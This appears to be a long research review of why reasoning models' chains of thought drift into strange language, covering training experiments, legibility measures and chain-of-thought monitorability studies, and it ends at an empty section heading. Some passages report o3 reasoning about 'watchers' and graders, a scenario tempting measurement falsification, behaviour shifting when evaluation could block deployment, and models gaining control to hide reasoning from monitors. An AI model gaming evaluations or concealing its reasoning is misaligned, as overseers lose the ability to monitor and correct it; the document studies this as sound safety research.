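OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how a habit of putting goblins and gremlins in metaphors spread through the company's models. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for this personality had favored answers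 that mentioned the creatures.

The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As mentions of goblins and gremlins increased in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI then found many such mentions in the supervised examples for GPT-5.5. It never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, but the model still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

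The supervised examples probably contributed to the goblins in GPT-5.5's answers, but OpenAI didn't isolate their effect. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have acted on it directly. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data, so the results of the fix don't separate the two effects either. The case shows how a verbal habit can get into the next model's training data. It isn't evidence that strange reasoning text spreads in the same way, because the goblins appeared in answers, where a reward had favored them.

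The Greek experiments offer a more controlled example of a model adopting its teacher's writing style. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested their models on math problems that people had translated into Greek, and on others translated by the teacher, the commercial model that had written the mathematical reasoning examples. The original Qwen model scored 4.9 points lower on the teacher's translations than on the human ones, while three fine-tuned versions scored 1.1 to 2.8 points higher. The fine-tuned models had apparently adapted to the teacher's Greek. The teacher's writing was also repetitive. In one check, all 24 of its solutions began the same way unless the prompt forbade stock openings.

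Direct evidence that models inherit oddities in their reasoning text is more limited. OpenAI could test whether GPT-5 could have picked up its odd words from o3's reasoning by fine-tuning one copy of a base model on that reasoning and another on rewritten versions of the same solutions, then giving both the same reinforcement learning.

A model can pick up an older model's habits without anyone choosing the older model as a teacher. DeepSeek did not deliberately include synthetic text when pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base, but it noticed that some of the web pages in the data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Those pages would mostly carry the style of published answers, since OpenAI keeps its models' raw reasoning private. When companies publish full chains of thought, as DeepSeek and Alibaba do, the reasoning style can more easily reach later base models.

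## Whether the tasks are new to the model

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score by increasing the frequency of solutions it already writes, which researchers call *behaviour sharpening*. Training can also produce methods the base model never used. Sullivan and Koller propose that language drift is a side effect of finding these new methods. They argue that when a model has to find new behaviour, some of the changes will be in its language, because the reward doesn't constrain the wording. If sharpening is enough, the model should stay close to the text it started with, as RL's Razor predicts.

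If this is right, the same reward could make one model's reasoning drift from natural language but not another's, depending on how far each base model was from solving the training tasks. Drift would also be hard to avoid in the most advanced models, because companies most need reinforcement learning for tasks that models can't do yet.

### An experiment with three small models

To test this, Sullivan and Koller needed a task that was new to some models and came with human solutions for comparison. They used the GSM8K math problems with three small base models: Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, Google's Gemma-3-1B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. These problems are easy for current models, but Llama and Gemma are weak enough that they can stand in for hard problems. Sullivan and Koller trained each base model five times with RLVR, using DAPO and different random seeds, and five times with supervised fine-tuning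 on the human solutions, for a total of 30 runs. They chose the settings for all the runs through a search beforehand.

The base models' accuracy figures are harder to interpret because, after answering a question, these models tended to make up another and answer that too. The reward counted only the last answer in the text, so a base model could solve the original problem and get no credit. Sullivan and Koller therefore also counted how often the first of several answers was correct.

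| Accuracy on GSM8K | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, first of several answers | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Base model, last or only answer | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| After RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |

Adding the first two rows gives a rough estimate of how many problems each base model could already solve. For Qwen this is 61%, although it would have earned reward on only 20%. RLVR raised the rewarded figure to 79%, so the share of the improvement that Qwen could have got just by learning to stop is

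$$\frac{0.61 - 0.20}{0.79 - 0.20} = \frac{0.41}{0.59} \approx 0.70$$

By the same calculation, stopping accounts for about 29% of Llama's improvement and 18% of Gemma's. Most of the improvement in both models must have come from something else, and Sullivan and Koller take this as a clear sign of new behaviour. They therefore expected RLVR to make Llama and Gemma less legible, but not Qwen.

Legibility was measured by how often three small chat models could guess the final answer from a truncated chain of thought. Each chain was cut at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. The chat models didn't see the question, so they couldn't solve the problem themselves. A guess counted as a success if it matched the answer given by the model that wrote the chain, even if that answer was wrong.

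In a second test, the readers were the other four copies of the same model given the same kind of training. The score for both tests is the area under a curve of differences between RLVR text and fine-tuned text. A negative score means the RLVR text was harder to follow. Because the two kinds of training led to different accuracies, Sullivan and Koller repeated each test with checkpoints of roughly equal accuracy.

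| Legibility of RLVR text minus fine-tuned text | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models reading, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Chat models reading, matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Other copies reading, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Other copies reading, matched accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

The results match the prediction for all three models, but the differences may be small. Each area depends on the spacing between the ten cutting points. With a spacing of 0.1, Qwen's +0.56 would mean an average gap of about 62 percentage points, which is implausible because nobody can guess much from the first half of a solution. A spacing of 1 is more plausible, and would make Llama's −0.24 an average gap of about 3 percentage points.

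Sullivan and Koller conclude from the tests between copies that each RLVR run of Llama and Gemma drifted in its own direction. If so, a copy trained on the same data might be no better than an unrelated model at monitoring another copy. But the fine-tuned copies had all learned from the same human solutions, which should make their text easy for one another to follow. A more direct test would check whether an RLVR copy can continue its own partial text better than another RLVR copy's.

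### Other explanations for the result

Qwen was the only model that could solve many of the problems before reinforcement learning, but it also has more parameters and different pretraining text, so the models differed in more than how new the tasks were to them. With three models, the one with the most sharpening would be the least affected one time in three by chance.

Sullivan and Koller used base models to avoid any that had been trained on the test material in later training, but this doesn't rule out exposure during pretraining. This is a particular concern for Qwen, because Qwen2.5's pretraining text included a lot of synthetic data, as Zeng and colleagues noted. If some of it resembled GSM8K solutions, Qwen would have started out able to solve such problems and write the solutions clearly. That writing style could have kept its text readable, much as a cold start might, whether or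 not the task was new.

It also isn't clear that Llama and Gemma learned anything new. The estimate above counts only one kind of sharpening, learning to stop. Llama's base model solved about 8% of the problems, and DAPO sampled at least 64 attempts at each question. If a model solves a question 8% of the time, 64 attempts will include at least one correct solution 99.5% of the time. RLVR could therefore have raised accuracy from 8% to 23% by making those solutions more frequent, which is still sharpening. But the 8% is an average, and the base model may have had almost no chance on many questions. Researchers could test this by sampling the base model hundreds of times per question and checking whether RLVR helps on the questions the base model never solved.

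The legibility test has a different weakness, which is that a reader can fail to guess the answer when the language is clear but the reasoning is bad. In one problem, Lily made 50 friends and Amy made 20 more than Lily. A Gemma copy trained with RLVR writes that Lily has 50 + 50 = 100 friends, then adds 20 and gets the correct total of 120. The words are all ordinary, but nobody reading the first part could predict the last step. Matching the checkpoints for accuracy only partly helps, since one of two equally accurate models can still write much worse steps.

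Some of the changes do concern language. In the examples Sullivan and Koller print, Llama's RLVR copies repeatedly begin sentences with "The number of" or "The total", and put brackets around single numbers, as in 4 × (20). This English is stilted but far more readable than the gibberish in METR's excerpts from GPT-5. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that their small models don't show drift that severe.

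Gemma's results also fit poorly with a simple version of the hypothesis. By the stopping estimate, Gemma had even less to sharpen than Llama, so it should have drifted further, but its legibility gap was smaller. Sullivan and Koller suggest that the task was too hard for Gemma, so training had few correct answers to reinforce and couldn't move the model far from where it started. That is reasonable, but it implies that drift should be small on easy tasks, largest on moderately hard ones and small again on very hard ones. Results from three models on one dataset aren't enough to test for that pattern.

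### Unfamiliar tasks in other training runs

Other projects suggest that a model can drift without learning a new task. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* took a small model that had already learned to reason from R1's output and trained it further on GSM8K. When sampling was unusually random, the model filled its reasoning with nonsense tokens while its accuracy held steady or rose. Sharpening alone can also change a model's style, as when Zhao and colleagues' models settled on one of the formats in their pretraining text.

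A model can also learn difficult new tasks and stay readable. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou et al., 2025) describes ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model from the research lab FutureHouse. FutureHouse trained it on 640,730 chemistry problems, such as proposing a molecule with a given formula or predicting the product of a reaction. On many of these tasks, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded less than 1% of the time. Chemistry experts still judged ether0's reasoning to be generally coherent.

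One of its solutions shows how a new task can lead to new vocabulary without making the text unreadable. The model had to identify a molecule called azaleatin but didn't seem to have learned the name. It worked out that the molecule was quercetin, a plant pigment, with an extra methyl group, and called it "Quercetin-C". The model made up the name, but a chemist can tell from the context what it means.

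ether0 isn't a clean counterexample, because FutureHouse cleaned up the reasoning partway through training. Narayanan and colleagues first fine-tuned a Mistral model on 14,021 short summaries of R1's reasoning. They then trained seven specialist models with GRPO, each on related tasks, and collected their correct answers. Before using these to train a single general model, they removed answers with poor reasoning or non-English text. The general model then went through another round of GRPO. The filters may have removed drift that the specialists had developed, and there are no published counts of what they caught.

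The novelty of the tasks also can't explain why R1 was more readable than R1-Zero, because the two models share a base model and learned much the same kinds of problem. New tasks may make drift possible, while the supervised examples and other rewards determine how much of it remains.

Reasoning about robot control also stayed orderly in one project. *$R^3$* (2026) compares a model's reasoning about the same 30 scenes at three stages of training. The base model's reasoning was chaotic and sometimes rambled. After an intermediate stage, it was terse and followed a fixed template. Reinforcement learning then made it fuller without breaking the template in any of the samples inspected. The intermediate stage, which introduced the template, may have worked like a cold start, and 30 scenes are too few to detect occasional strange passages.

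Forecasting seems to have caused more trouble. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training on 100,000 questions about future events could push models towards nonsense or non-English text. The researchers then deducted reward for both, and for failing to explain the forecast. The likely cause is noise in the reward. An event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, so good reasoning often goes unrewarded and bad reasoning is sometimes rewarded. This weakens the connection between reasoning and reward, so training is slow to remove nonsense. But the researchers noticed the drift while stabilising their training, and they didn't compare it with a run on less noisy questions.

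### Training on math, code, science or instructions

Comparing these projects can't isolate the effect of the subject, because they also used different models and methods. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju varied the subject directly in their ICML paper *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026). They trained copies of two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, on math, code, science, instruction following or a mixture of these. In instruction-following tasks, a program checks whether the response obeys explicit constraints. All the training used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and a small one for format.

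Their measure is monitorability, not readability. They add a hint to a question that points to a wrong answer, for example by claiming that a Stanford professor endorses it. Another model then reads the response and judges whether the hint influenced it. The score is

$$\text{TPR} \times \sqrt{\text{TNR}_0 \times \text{TNR}_1}$$

TPR is the share of hint-driven answers that the monitor catches, adjusted for cases where the model would have given the same wrong answer anyway. TNR₀ is the share of responses to questions without a hint that the monitor correctly clears, and TNR₁ is the same share for responses where the model was given a hint but didn't follow it. If the monitor catches 75% of the hint-driven answers and clears 90% of the responses in each of the other two groups, the score is about 0.68.

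The table shows the average change for the two models on science, code and general-knowledge tests.

| Training data | Best gain by step 300 | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four subjects | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Math, code and science | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Math | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably a little too high, because Xiong and colleagues took the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, and some checkpoints score well by luck. The ranking is more informative. Training on all four subjects led to the largest total gain and was the only option that kept improving scores much after step 300. Xiong and colleagues credit the diversity of the data, but the mixture also contained more questions. At 128 questions per step, the copies trained on math would have seen each of their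 5,000 questions about 20 times over the run, compared with five or six times for the full mixture. Less repetition might explain part of the difference.

Instruction-following data also helped when it came later. Qwen3-4B peaked at 0.639 and the distilled model at 0.566 after training on the other three subjects for 600 steps and then on instructions for another 600. Copies trained only on the three subjects, for 800 steps, peaked at 0.542 and 0.420. The runs with instructions were longer, but the small late gains in the table suggest that extra steps alone wouldn't have closed the gap. Training only on instructions wasn't always best, since the distilled model then peaked at just 0.388 and got worse at other tasks.

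As a partial explanation, Xiong and colleagues report that copies with higher scores paid more attention to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering. Attention here measures how strongly the network draws on earlier text when it produces each token. Training a model to obey detailed instructions may make it more likely to mention whatever the prompt contains, including a hint. This would raise the monitorability score without making the wording clearer, and Xiong and colleagues warn that it could give a false sense of security.

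Xiong and colleagues' results on difficulty are more directly relevant to novelty. They trained the distilled model for 400 steps on three sets of math problems, sorted by how often a model had solved them in 16 attempts. Average monitorability was 0.39 after training on easy problems, 0.36 after a mixture and 0.21 after hard ones. On math tests, the scores were 0.45, 0.41 and 0.06. They think the model produced too few correct answers on the hard problems for sharpening to occur, so monitorability didn't improve as it usually does.

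Sullivan and Koller give a similar reason for Gemma's smaller drift, although in Gemma's case the lack of learning limited a harm rather than preventing a benefit. Both papers also associate sharpening with reasoning that is easier for an observer to use. In most of Xiong and colleagues' tests, checkpoints that were more certain of each next token had higher monitorability. On a set of medical questions, the correlation between uncertainty and monitorability was −0.82 for the distilled model. But certainty also changes with the amount and kind of training, so the correlation doesn't show that sharpening improved monitorability.

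None of these scores measure whether the text had become strange. A model could write "prof says B, go B" and still score very well. Both original models had also learned from long reasoning examples before the experiment, so they probably started with a readable style.

### The same model on different tests

A model trained on one subject may write differently when tested on another. When Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on science alone, its monitorability fell slightly on science tests and much more on code tests. Strange text on science questions therefore doesn't show that science training caused it.

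Most evidence on how the subject of a task affects language mixing comes from testing finished models. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* compares 18 school and university subjects in 15 languages. It measures mixing by *entropy*, which is zero when every line of the reasoning is in one language and rises as the lines spread more evenly over several. Entropy was higher in science, technology and mathematics than in the humanities and social sciences, although accuracy was similar. For the 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, entropy was 0.39 in college mathematics and 0.20 in college computer science. Mixing therefore seems to depend on the subject as well as on difficulty.

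Some of that difference could come from the measurement, because the software that labels each line's language is often unsure about lines made up mostly of symbols, which are common in mathematics. Difficulty also has an effect within a single kind of puzzle. On problems about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, language mixing mostly increased as the number of characters rose from two to eight. Longer reasoning on harder puzzles may explain some of this increase, since Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview switched between Chinese and English slightly more often per token in its longer answers.

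A model's reasoning can stay readable on hard questions. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues tested two Gemini models, GPT-OSS-120B, R1 and Qwen3-235B on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, abstract visual puzzles and the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. A judge model scored the legibility of each chain of thought from 0 to 4, and none scored below 2. The averages ranged from 97.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with R1 at 99.2%.

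Emmons and colleagues confirmed that the judge could detect bad text by testing it on deliberately damaged reasoning, including text rewritten to imitate the strange style that Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported. The damaged versions scored between 0% and about 50%. But the results for the five models cover only correct answers, which leaves out many cases where a model got stuck. This omission, along with the hosting problems in Jose's experiment, may partly explain why the results look so different from Jose's finding that text was less legible on harder questions. The averages also combine all four tests, so they can't show whether legibility is worse in one subject than another.

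For long agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions and responds to the results, the published figures describe individual models. OpenAI built GPT-5.3-Codex for coding, but hasn't said whether its training tasks explain why it mixes scripts more than GPT-5. The higher rate of odd words in o3's reasoning on science questions doesn't show which training tasks caused the habit. To find out, researchers could train copies of one model on mathematics, code or agent tasks alone and score the readability of each copy on all three. Xiong and colleagues already have most of this design for mathematics and code, so scoring the readability of their existing checkpoints would be an easy first step.

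## How much reinforcement learning, and with what settings

Perhaps the simplest explanation for drift is that it builds up with the amount of reinforcement learning. A reward for correct answers doesn't constrain the wording, so the wording can shift with every update. If so, text should read more strangely at later checkpoints of a run than at earlier ones, and in models with more reinforcement learning than in models with less. Evidence from single runs somewhat supports this, but comparisons between models mostly don't.

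### Changes within a single run

Checkpoints from one run share a base model and supervised examples, so differences between them must come from the training in between. R1-Zero should be a good test, since it went through about 5.3 million attempts without a cold start. But DeepSeek doesn't seem to have published counts of mixed-language text from successive checkpoints, so the mixing could have grown steadily or appeared early and stayed.

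Two smaller models provide better evidence. Language mixing increased with the amount of training in both DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter model and the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues followed.

The evidence for o3 comes from Schoen and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI, who found that words like "watchers" became more common and changed meaning during training. They counted these words in five test scenarios, where the early checkpoints rarely used them.

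The ordinary word "reward" followed the same pattern, which complicates the result. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use *metagaming* for reasoning about oversight or feedback that isn't part of the scenario's story, and o3 did more of it as training went on. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI hadn't trained it on such scenarios. A model that writes more about graders will use words for them more often, even if it writes plainly, so some of the rise in "watchers" reflects a change of topic. The drift is in the choice of such an odd word and the change in what it referred to.

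Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming. In one scenario, where the model records measurements that exceed a limit and may have an incentive to falsify them, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The task mattered more, and the same amount of training affected the text differently from one task to another. In another scenario, the model learned that a high score on a test would block its deployment, and later checkpoints reasoned more about being evaluated. The increase disappeared when Schoen and Nitishinskaya changed the scenario so that a low score would block deployment.

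Schoen and Nitishinskaya also saw metagaming grow in more recent runs. In another experiment, models that had already been through safety training reasoned more about rewards after extra capabilities training, though they haven't studied this in depth. These results suggest that the amount of training affects this kind of reasoning, but they don't show how the reasoning would have changed under other settings. OpenAI also hasn't said whether the tasks or settings stayed the same throughout o3's run.

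In a small training run at Google, however, the model's use of words related to *reward hacking*, or earning reward without doing the task as intended, stayed roughly constant. The reward in this run didn't depend on the chain of thought. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes this result from the safety card of Gemini 4 Argon. The result covers only one group of words in a run that Google didn't use for a product, but it shows that talk about gaming the reward doesn't always increase with training.

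### Comparing models with different amounts of training

The few published figures seem to fit the simple hypothesis that more reinforcement learning makes a model less readable. R1-Zero had far more updates than the finished R1 or Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model, and it is the least readable of the three. But it was the only one that wasn't first trained on example reasoning (a "cold start"), which could equally explain the ranking. Update counts are also hard to compare, because companies use different numbers of attempts per update and attempts vary greatly in length.

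Observers who have read a lot of reasoning text think the wider pattern is evidence against the hypothesis. nostalgebraist finds o3's reasoning stranger than that of any other lab's models, but says that some of those models probably had much more reinforcement learning than o3. The comparison covers Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, and models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and several other Chinese companies. If the amount of training were the main cause, at least some of these models should have developed a vocabulary as odd as o3's.

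The comparison's weak point is that nostalgebraist has to infer how much reinforcement learning a model had from its abilities and release date, because labs rarely publish how much computing power they use for it. Schoen's objection that outsiders don't know what labs did to the reasoning text also applies here. nostalgebraist replies that an explanation relying on unseen countermeasures could account for any result. Both points seem fair. The comparison is good evidence that a model can end up readable after a lot of reinforcement learning, but weak evidence about why.

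OpenAI has published the *perplexity* of its base models, which measures how well they predict text (lower is better). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close, although the models are almost three years apart, and concludes that most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining. GPT-5.2 may therefore have had more reinforcement learning than o3, although better methods could also explain the progress.

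The GPT-5.2 reasoning that OpenAI has made public looks cleaner than o3's. Apollo counted almost no foreign script in the reasoning of one GPT-5.2 version, and a participant in the debate between Schoen and nostalgebraist noted that two published chains of thought contain none of o3's strange words. Two samples can't establish much. Schoen adds that the tidier style of OpenAI's recent models is itself a reason to suspect that the company trained the reasoning text directly.

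### OpenAI's monitorability studies

OpenAI knows how long its own runs were, and it compares them in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) using 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Some evaluations change a task, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the model. Others test whether the monitor can identify the steps a model took, such as which theorem it used in a proof, or predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

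The score is the monitor's accuracy on cases that have the property multiplied by its accuracy on cases that don't. A monitor that is right on 80% of the first group and 90% of the second scores 0.72.

The study lists several ways in which reinforcement learning might make a model harder to monitor. Length limits encourage shorter reasoning. A model may learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in low reward, even if nobody penalises the reasoning itself. The text might also drift through random noise in the updates, as in the "lantern" example.

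OpenAI tracked monitorability over two of its large training runs. The scores rose in the early steps and changed little afterwards. OpenAI concludes that reinforcement learning at that scale doesn't harm monitorability much, but warns that it has only two data points and that much larger runs might turn out differently. The early rise resembles the result from Xiong and colleagues, whose small models made most of their gains in the first 300 steps.

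A flat monitorability score is good news for automated oversight, but it's compatible with wording that gets steadily stranger, and so with the finding that o3's words changed meaning during training. In its main results, OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. That model shares some of o3's verbal habits, so it may correctly interpret a word like "watchers" that would puzzle a person. Even a monitor without those habits could often work out the meaning from context.

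In November 2026, OpenAI published a less optimistic study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* It uses two indirect measures. The first is how well a model can reason without writing anything down. The second, *controllability*, is how well a model can change its chain of thought when told to. A model that scores highly on either could more easily hide its reasoning from a monitor.

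The study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability, or how much control a model has over its reasoning. Better pretraining, as measured by perplexity, and some changes to the network's design improve a model's ability to reason without written steps. OpenAI calls the measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Inc. Russia reported that the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and that those with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in separate tests.

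The finding on controllability is surprising because an earlier study found the opposite. In that study, which OpenAI published in March 2026, researchers gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that RLVR reduced the success rate more than tenfold over training. DeepSeek-R1 followed the instructions only 0.1% of the time. GPT-5.2, told to avoid "XOR", noted that it had used the word and then used it four more times.

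The length of the reasoning may explain part of this. In the March study, controllability fell as chains of thought got longer, and it's easier to avoid a word for 200 tokens than for 20,000. If reinforcement learning makes a model write more, that alone will lower the score. But length can't explain all of the recent increase. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives OpenAI's success rates for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens as 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. These models also differ in pretraining and design, so the increase can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

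These studies measure things other than readability, and in some cases the results can be completely unrelated to it. A model could obey an instruction to avoid the word "chromosome" while writing either excellent English or gibberish. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything may still write clearly when it does write.

The ability to reason without writing also depends heavily on things other than reinforcement learning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that this ability rises as base models get better at predicting text. Astra's design probably adds to it. *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* (Understanding AI) explains that Astra passes information through some layers of its network more than once before writing each token, which lets it do more computation between words. If later models write shorter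 or vaguer reasoning, that alone won't show that longer reinforcement learning runs were the reason.

### Experiments with temperature, entropy and KL

Outsiders can't rerun o3's training with different settings, but they can run such experiments on small models. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the AI safety research programme SPAR, used two Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Both had learned to reason from R1's output. The researchers trained them on math problems with GRPO, typically with 128 problems per step and five attempts at each, and updated only a small set of added weights. Grok 4 Fast, a model from xAI, scored the readability of their reasoning from 0 to 100.

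They tried sampling temperatures from 0.9 to 1.5. If z_i is the score the network gives to token i, the probability of writing it at temperature τ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A higher temperature makes the probabilities of different tokens more even. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model writes the expected next token 99.99% of the time, and 100,000 odd tokens share the remaining 0.01% equally. The chance of writing an odd token rises to about 1.2% at 1.3 and about 9% at 1.5. A 200-token solution would contain about two odd tokens at 1.3 and 18 at 1.5. Real models don't spread their probability this evenly, but the example shows how a modest increase in temperature can add many tokens that the model would otherwise almost never write.

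Some of the runs also had an *entropy bonus*, extra reward for being uncertain about the next token. The bonus was the total entropy (a measure of that uncertainty) over the whole answer, multiplied by 0.005. If entropy averages 0.5 nats per token over 300 tokens, the bonus is 0.75, which is large if a correct answer earns 1.

| Settings | Training problems | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Lower temperatures | GSM8K | Few abnormal outputs, with some exceptions |
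| Temperature 1.5 with entropy bonus | GSM8K | More and more nonsense tokens; accuracy steady or rising |
| Temperature 1.5 without the bonus, or 1.3 with it | GSM8K | Little or no nonsense |
| Temperature 1.5 without the bonus | About 64,000 from Big-Math, a larger set | Some nonsense, even when later sampled at temperature 1 |
| Reward for divergence (negative KL coefficient), standard or high temperature | GSM8K | Clear reasoning, often followed by long strings of junk |
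| Reward for divergence, temperature 0.3 | GSM8K | Often fully legible |

In one sample from the run with temperature 1.5 and the entropy bonus, the model had to work out how many weeks of babysitting at $80 a week would pay for an $800 phone after a $240 trade-in. It wrote in ordinary English that $800 − $240 = $560 and that $560 / $80 = 7 weeks, but between and inside those sentences it added gibberish made up of scraps of programming code, Thai, Korean and Arabic.

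All the steps needed for the answer were in plain text, so the model wasn't using the gibberish as a code and had apparently learned to ignore it. Occasionally a strange token replaced a name or a word like "next", but a reader could still follow the calculation. The researchers didn't delete the gibberish and measure the effect, partly because the edited text would be unfamiliar to the model. As a better test, they suggest training one copy of the original model on the unedited solutions and another on the same solutions without the gibberish, then comparing their accuracy.

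One commenter on the project expects a longer run to give a different result. If the odd tokens are always present, a model that sometimes benefits from them will earn slightly more reward than one that never does, so the gibberish might be useless early in training and useful later. No run in the project was long enough to test this.

The Big-Math experiment is the most direct comparison because it included a control model trained at temperature 1. When the researchers sampled both models at temperature 1 after training, the one trained at 1.5 still wrote occasional nonsense, so the nonsense was learned and not just a side effect of random sampling. However, the control model's incorrect answers were less legible than those of the model trained at 1.5. The researchers think the high-temperature model may first have concentrated its probability on fewer tokens, to compensate for the randomness,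 and only later learned to tolerate noise. They can't explain why nonsense appeared here without an entropy bonus, when GSM8K seemed to require one.

### Paying the model to diverge

The SPAR researchers tried KL penalties with coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. They also reversed the sign, so that the model received more reward for moving further from the reference model. If the model could easily develop an efficient private language, rewarding it for departing from its usual text might be expected to produce one.

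The models found a much easier way to increase the divergence. They often solved the problem in normal English and then added junk, in one case hundreds of repetitions of an exclamation mark and a dollar sign. This makes sense given how the divergence is calculated. With DeepSeek's formula, a token that the trained model is nearly certain to write, and that the reference model would write one time in a million, adds about 12.8. Such a token might spoil the answer if it came in the middle of the calculation, but it does no harm once the calculation is finished.

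Low temperature largely prevented this. At 0.3, models trained with a coefficient of −0.05 often stayed completely legible after two passes through the training problems, even though they were still rewarded for diverging. A token that is 1,000 times less likely than the expected one at temperature 1 is about 10 billion times less likely at 0.3. The model would almost never write it, so training had almost no chance to reinforce it.

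It's less clear how well an ordinary KL penalty protects readability. For the positive coefficients, the project doesn't report readability scores, only accuracy and how often the models used the word "determine", a simple test of controllability. The experiments with negative coefficients show that rewarding divergence can produce junk, but not that a stronger penalty would have kept o3's vocabulary normal.

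### Why settings can matter more than steps

The phone sample comes from step 188 of 234. With 128 questions per step and five attempts at each, the model had made about 120,000 attempts by then, roughly 2% as many as R1-Zero made over its whole run. Its text was already much stranger than R1-Zero's. Other models trained on the same problems at lower temperatures kept writing mostly normal text. The number of steps alone can't explain these differences.

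More training steps strengthen whatever tendencies the settings create. Temperature affects which tokens appear in the attempts, and GRPO can reinforce only those tokens. Thousands more updates may not make an odd word common if the model almost never produces it, but when odd words appear throughout the attempts, updates that reinforce correct answers will reinforce those words too. Training also teaches models to tolerate this noise, because those that can still reach the answer despite it receive more reward.

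An entropy bonus can keep changing the text after the model has learned the task. Suppose all five attempts at a question are correct, so a reward for correctness alone would have no effect, but the answers also earn bonuses of 0.70, 0.72, 0.74, 0.76 and 0.78. These differences are tiny, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, about 0.028, so the most uncertain answer gets an advantage of +1.41 and the least uncertain gets −1.41. Since the answers are all correct, the whole update favors uncertainty. This may be why the models' text kept getting stranger while their accuracy held steady, and why removing the bonus made such a difference on GSM8K.

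The amount of training still matters once the settings allow drift. A commenter who had trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast events found that a higher temperature produced more gibberish, and sooner, and called temperature an "overall accelerant". This is only an anecdote, because the run also used a reward for staying near a target length and the commenter had deleted the logs. But it suggests why two runs of equal length could end with very different text, and it is consistent with DeepSeek's decision to lower the temperature for R1's second stage.

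### Differences from o3's vocabulary

The SPAR results show that training settings can cause drift, but they probably don't show that settings caused o3's drift. Much of the small models' gibberish was unrelated to the problem, whereas o3's "watchers" and "scoreboard" are English words that loosely fit their sentences and refer to something. A reader can skip a fragment of Thai in an arithmetic problem about phones, but would miss part of o3's thought by skipping "watchers".

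The SPAR researchers found it notable that their models ended up with such foreign tokens instead of euphemisms. They suggest that a completely unfamiliar token may be easier for a model to ignore, since it has less influence on what comes next. An English word in a plausible place is harder to ignore, so a run that produces words like o3's may involve some pressure other than noise. Because the temperature applied to the whole output, the gibberish also spread into the small models' final answers, while the complaints about o3 are mostly about its reasoning.

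Runs with different random seeds often settled on the same strange tokens, including "Schedulers", "Illuminate" and the Chinese 并不意味 ("does not mean"). This overlap is unlikely to be chance alone, so something in the shared starting model probably made these tokens easy to reach. If o3 and GPT-5 had a base model in common, a similar effect could explain the odd words they share, even if those words didn't help either model.

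The comparison is weakest for o3's repeated filler, such as "disclaim disclaim". This filler looks most like the SPAR gibberish, but Schoen attributes it mainly to safety training after the main reinforcement learning. OpenAI hasn't published the temperature, entropy bonus or KL coefficient it used for o3, so nobody outside the company can tell whether o3 had unusual settings or ordinary ones that happened to produce an unusual vocabulary.

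## Penalties on length and the compression explanation

Long reasoning takes a lot of compute because a model produces its text one token at a time. Many developers therefore reduce the reward for longer answers. According to the *compression hypothesis*, reasoning becomes strange because this penalty pushes a model to pack more meaning into each token, which turns its text into shorthand and eventually into a code that people can't read. In the comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*, Schoen expects some compression by default because "everyone uses various forms of length penalties".

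### How a length penalty works

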